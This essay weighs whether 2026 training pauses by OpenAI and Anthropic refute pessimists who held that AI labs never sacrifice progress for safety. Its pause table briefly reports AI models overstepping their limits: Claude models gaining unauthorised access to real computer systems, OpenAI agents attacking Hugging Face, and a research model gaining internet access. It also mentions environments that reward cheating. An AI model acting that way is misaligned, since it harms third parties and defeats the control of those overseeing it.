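Pessimists can make the opposite mistake of expecting labs never to hold back. Before the summer of 2026, two pessimists described evidence that would count against their view.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, described the labs' safety work as a set of shallow instincts in an organisation that maximises its own power. On this view, a lab will readily fund safety research and publish safety policies while they require little sacrifice, but will bend or drop them whenever they seriously interfere with its pursuit of power. Its employees may be entirely sincere, because their explanations adjust to whatever the lab does.

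Ruthenis asked whether any lab had done something for safety in the previous four years that had meaningfully cost it. He excluded anything that predictably improved the lab's publicity, fundraising or products. The only example he could think of was Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over the terms of their partnership, and he had changed his view somewhat because of it. He said he would think meaningfully better of Anthropic in either of two cases:

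- The partnership continued on unchanged terms and the department did not gradually wear the company down later.
- The partnership ended at great cost to Anthropic, but the company survived and remained a leading lab.

He expected neither.

A commenter who seemed to know a lab from the inside wrote that the people who develop new capabilities don't much mind giving 5% of the lab's computing power to safety research, but they hate delays to a release. Projects can share computing power, while lost time holds up everything that comes next. Another reader objected that safety teams that never delay anything may just provide good publicity. Both comments imply that a delay is a better test of a lab's priorities than a large safety budget.

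On 1 April, Mowshowitz asked readers to remind him if Anthropic made an extended and costly pause and he failed to admit that he had been wrong. He worried that labs would use their rivals' behaviour as a universal excuse to take any risk whenever holding back would be expensive.

### The pauses of 2026

Over the next eight months, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down parts of their work. The table is based mainly on the companies' own accounts, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The later events come from the reports on Amodei's essay, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, called environments,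 and receives rewards. Pretraining is the earlier stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

| When | What the company stopped | Limits | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: changes to its main RL environments, for about a month, and work on most new product features | A freeze on changes, not on all training | Too many flawed environments, and security that lagged behind its models |
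| After the July incidents | Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, for several weeks, and some cyber tests | Most RL had resumed by 31 August | Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: RL on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned RL run | Smaller-scale training continued | Its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities |
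| September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A release, not training | Safety concerns among its researchers |
| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research continued | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident behind it |

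### Did the pauses refute the cynics?

The pauses required sacrifices. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the monitored inference compute (the computing power models use when they run). Heath (2026) noted in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that this is not 20% of all OpenAI's inference, but still called it a substantial "compute tax". If lost time matters more to labs than computing power, the two-week pause is stronger evidence than the added compute.

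According to the newsletter *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, the pause was also the first time OpenAI had paused training on its own initiative over safety, though it had held back releases before, including GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4, which it delayed for seven months for alignment testing. The GPT-4 delay ended in March 2023, within the four years Ruthenis asked about, but he could reply that the testing also made GPT-4 a better product.

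Anthropic's measures in April are harder for a cynic to explain, because they came before the July incidents. Besides freezing the environments, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pretraining and RL to work on safeguards. Anthropic described all this only on 31 August, when it needed to reassure people. But if the account is accurate, the company began to slow some of its work within weeks of Mowshowitz's post and outsiders couldn't see it, so cynics who knew of no safety measures that slowed a lab's work that spring had incomplete evidence.

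The cynics' best argument is that nearly all these measures also served the companies' own interests. A lab whose models break into other companies' computers may lose customers and face lawsuits. Stolen model weights would help its rivals, and environments that reward cheating produce worse models. Most of the pauses were short and followed an embarrassing incident, after which even a lab that cared only about power might stop for a few weeks. And because OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down at around the same time, neither fell as far behind the other as it would have if it had slowed down alone.

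The labs' leaders still gave competitive reasons for moving quickly. In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd (quoted in Willison, 2026), but he thought the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI.

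The table uses invented figures to illustrate how much each pause should count. Suppose a reader starts with equal confidence in three views of Anthropic: that it never makes sacrifices for safety, that it makes them only when an incident forces it to, and that it makes them whenever it thinks this prudent. The table gives the chance of each event under each view, and then the reader's confidence in each view after each event.

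| View | Chance of a pause after an incident | Chance of a delay without one | Confidence after the summer pause | Confidence after the November delay as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pays | 10% | 2% | 6% | Under 1% |
| Pays when forced | 80% | 10% | 44% | 18% |
| Pays when prudent | 90% | 40% | 50% | 81% |

The summer pause is strong evidence against the view that Anthropic never makes sacrifices, but it hardly distinguishes the "forced" view from the "prudent" one. Most of the evidence for telling those two apart comes from the November delay, and it counts only if the delay was independent of the summer's events. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, but after months of bad publicity about AI agents, a company might feel forced to act without a new incident. If such a delay had a 30% chance under the "forced" view instead of 10%, the final figures would be about 40%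 for "forced" and 60% for "prudent". A full calculation would also include the withdrawal of the pause commitment in February, which counts against "prudent".

It is also uncertain how much Anthropic is really giving up by delaying. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. But UA.News reports that smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after the largest stock market launch on record, when it had already raised about $81 billion. A cynic could say that it waited until it had the money, but being listed could also make a delay more expensive. Heath had suggested in August that investors might react strongly if a listed company made a move like OpenAI's.

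The pauses refute the claim that labs never give up anything for safety, but they are consistent with the claim that labs give up only what they can lose without serious harm. A lab can race for most of the year and still stop for several weeks to repair its security.

### Whether the cynics changed their minds

Mowshowitz wrote in early September, in *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, that there had been "substantial pausing" over the summer, though neither company was fully pausing. He thought the suspension of high-risk training environments was plausibly much more expensive than the break in cyber tests. He was optimistic that both labs would take practical alignment work much more seriously for at least a while, but he also thought slowing down is a lot easier when it serves a company's commercial interests than when it is a sacrifice. He did not say that his April condition had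 been met, which seems reasonable, because a partial suspension of several weeks is hard to call an extended pause.

The November delay comes closer because it concerns the training of a whole new model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that Anthropic was making other sacrifices too, including moving many researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Mowshowitz didn't give a number in April for what he meant by "extended", so it is unclear whether six weeks qualifies. He asked for reminders, so readers could ask him what he meant.

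Habryka's Manifold question set a minimum delay of one month, and the November delay is longer. Anthropic gave protecting its model weights as one of the main reasons for it. But a delay counts only if the 2023 commitments caused it, and Anthropic had withdrawn or rewritten those commitments long before. Someone who bet on NO because they thought Anthropic would never hold back a model for security could therefore win the bet even though they were wrong about what Anthropic would do.

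Ruthenis had already changed his view somewhat before any of these pauses, because of the dispute with the Department of War. People can avoid such a revision by interpreting the dispute differently. One reply to him offered the "more cynical view" that Anthropic was asserting its power over the US government, and said that Altman's similar behaviour supported this. If a lab is judged to care only about power whether it gives in or refuses, the dispute can't be evidence either way.

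One commenter similarly suggested that OpenAI's finances were disappointing investors and that it paused in August to have an excuse. Another replied that the pause couldn't explain the disappointing results because they came before it. The first commenter's theory is possible, since companies do try to manage investors' expectations. But someone who can think of a selfish motive for every pause needs to say what kind of pause they would accept as unselfish.

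### When a broad view can survive wrong details

A cynic can reply that the labs are still competing, that Anthropic did drop its promise, and that a forecaster who correctly expected this shouldn't lose all credit over a detail like a six-week delay. This is fair if the forecaster's view never depended on the detail they got wrong. Someone who wrote in 2023 that competition would wear down voluntary promises could have been completely wrong about China without weakening their argument, because another competitor adds to the pressure.

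It is less fair to dismiss a wrong detail as a minor error if people used it to make decisions. Those who recommended jobs at Anthropic because it would stay behind the frontier can't dismiss that mistake now that it has reached the frontier. The same applies to cynics who said that working on safety inside a lab was pointless because labs never slow down. Both groups may still be right about competition in general, but their advice needs a new justification.

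The reply makes a view untestable when its holder decides only afterwards which details matter. For example, after a lab pauses, the claim that labs never sacrifice anything for safety may become the claim that they never sacrifice enough. The second claim may be true, but it is a different claim and must specify how much would be enough. Ruthenis excludes anything that improves a lab's publicity, which creates a similar problem because almost any visible sacrifice earns some praise. A fairer test would be whether the lab lost more than it gained.

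A cynic could set a better test now. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. If it does so while a rival releases a stronger model, that would be hard to reconcile with the view that labs stop only when they have little to lose. If pretraining starts on time, outsiders will learn much less, because they can't easily tell whether Anthropic finished the security work or lowered its standard.
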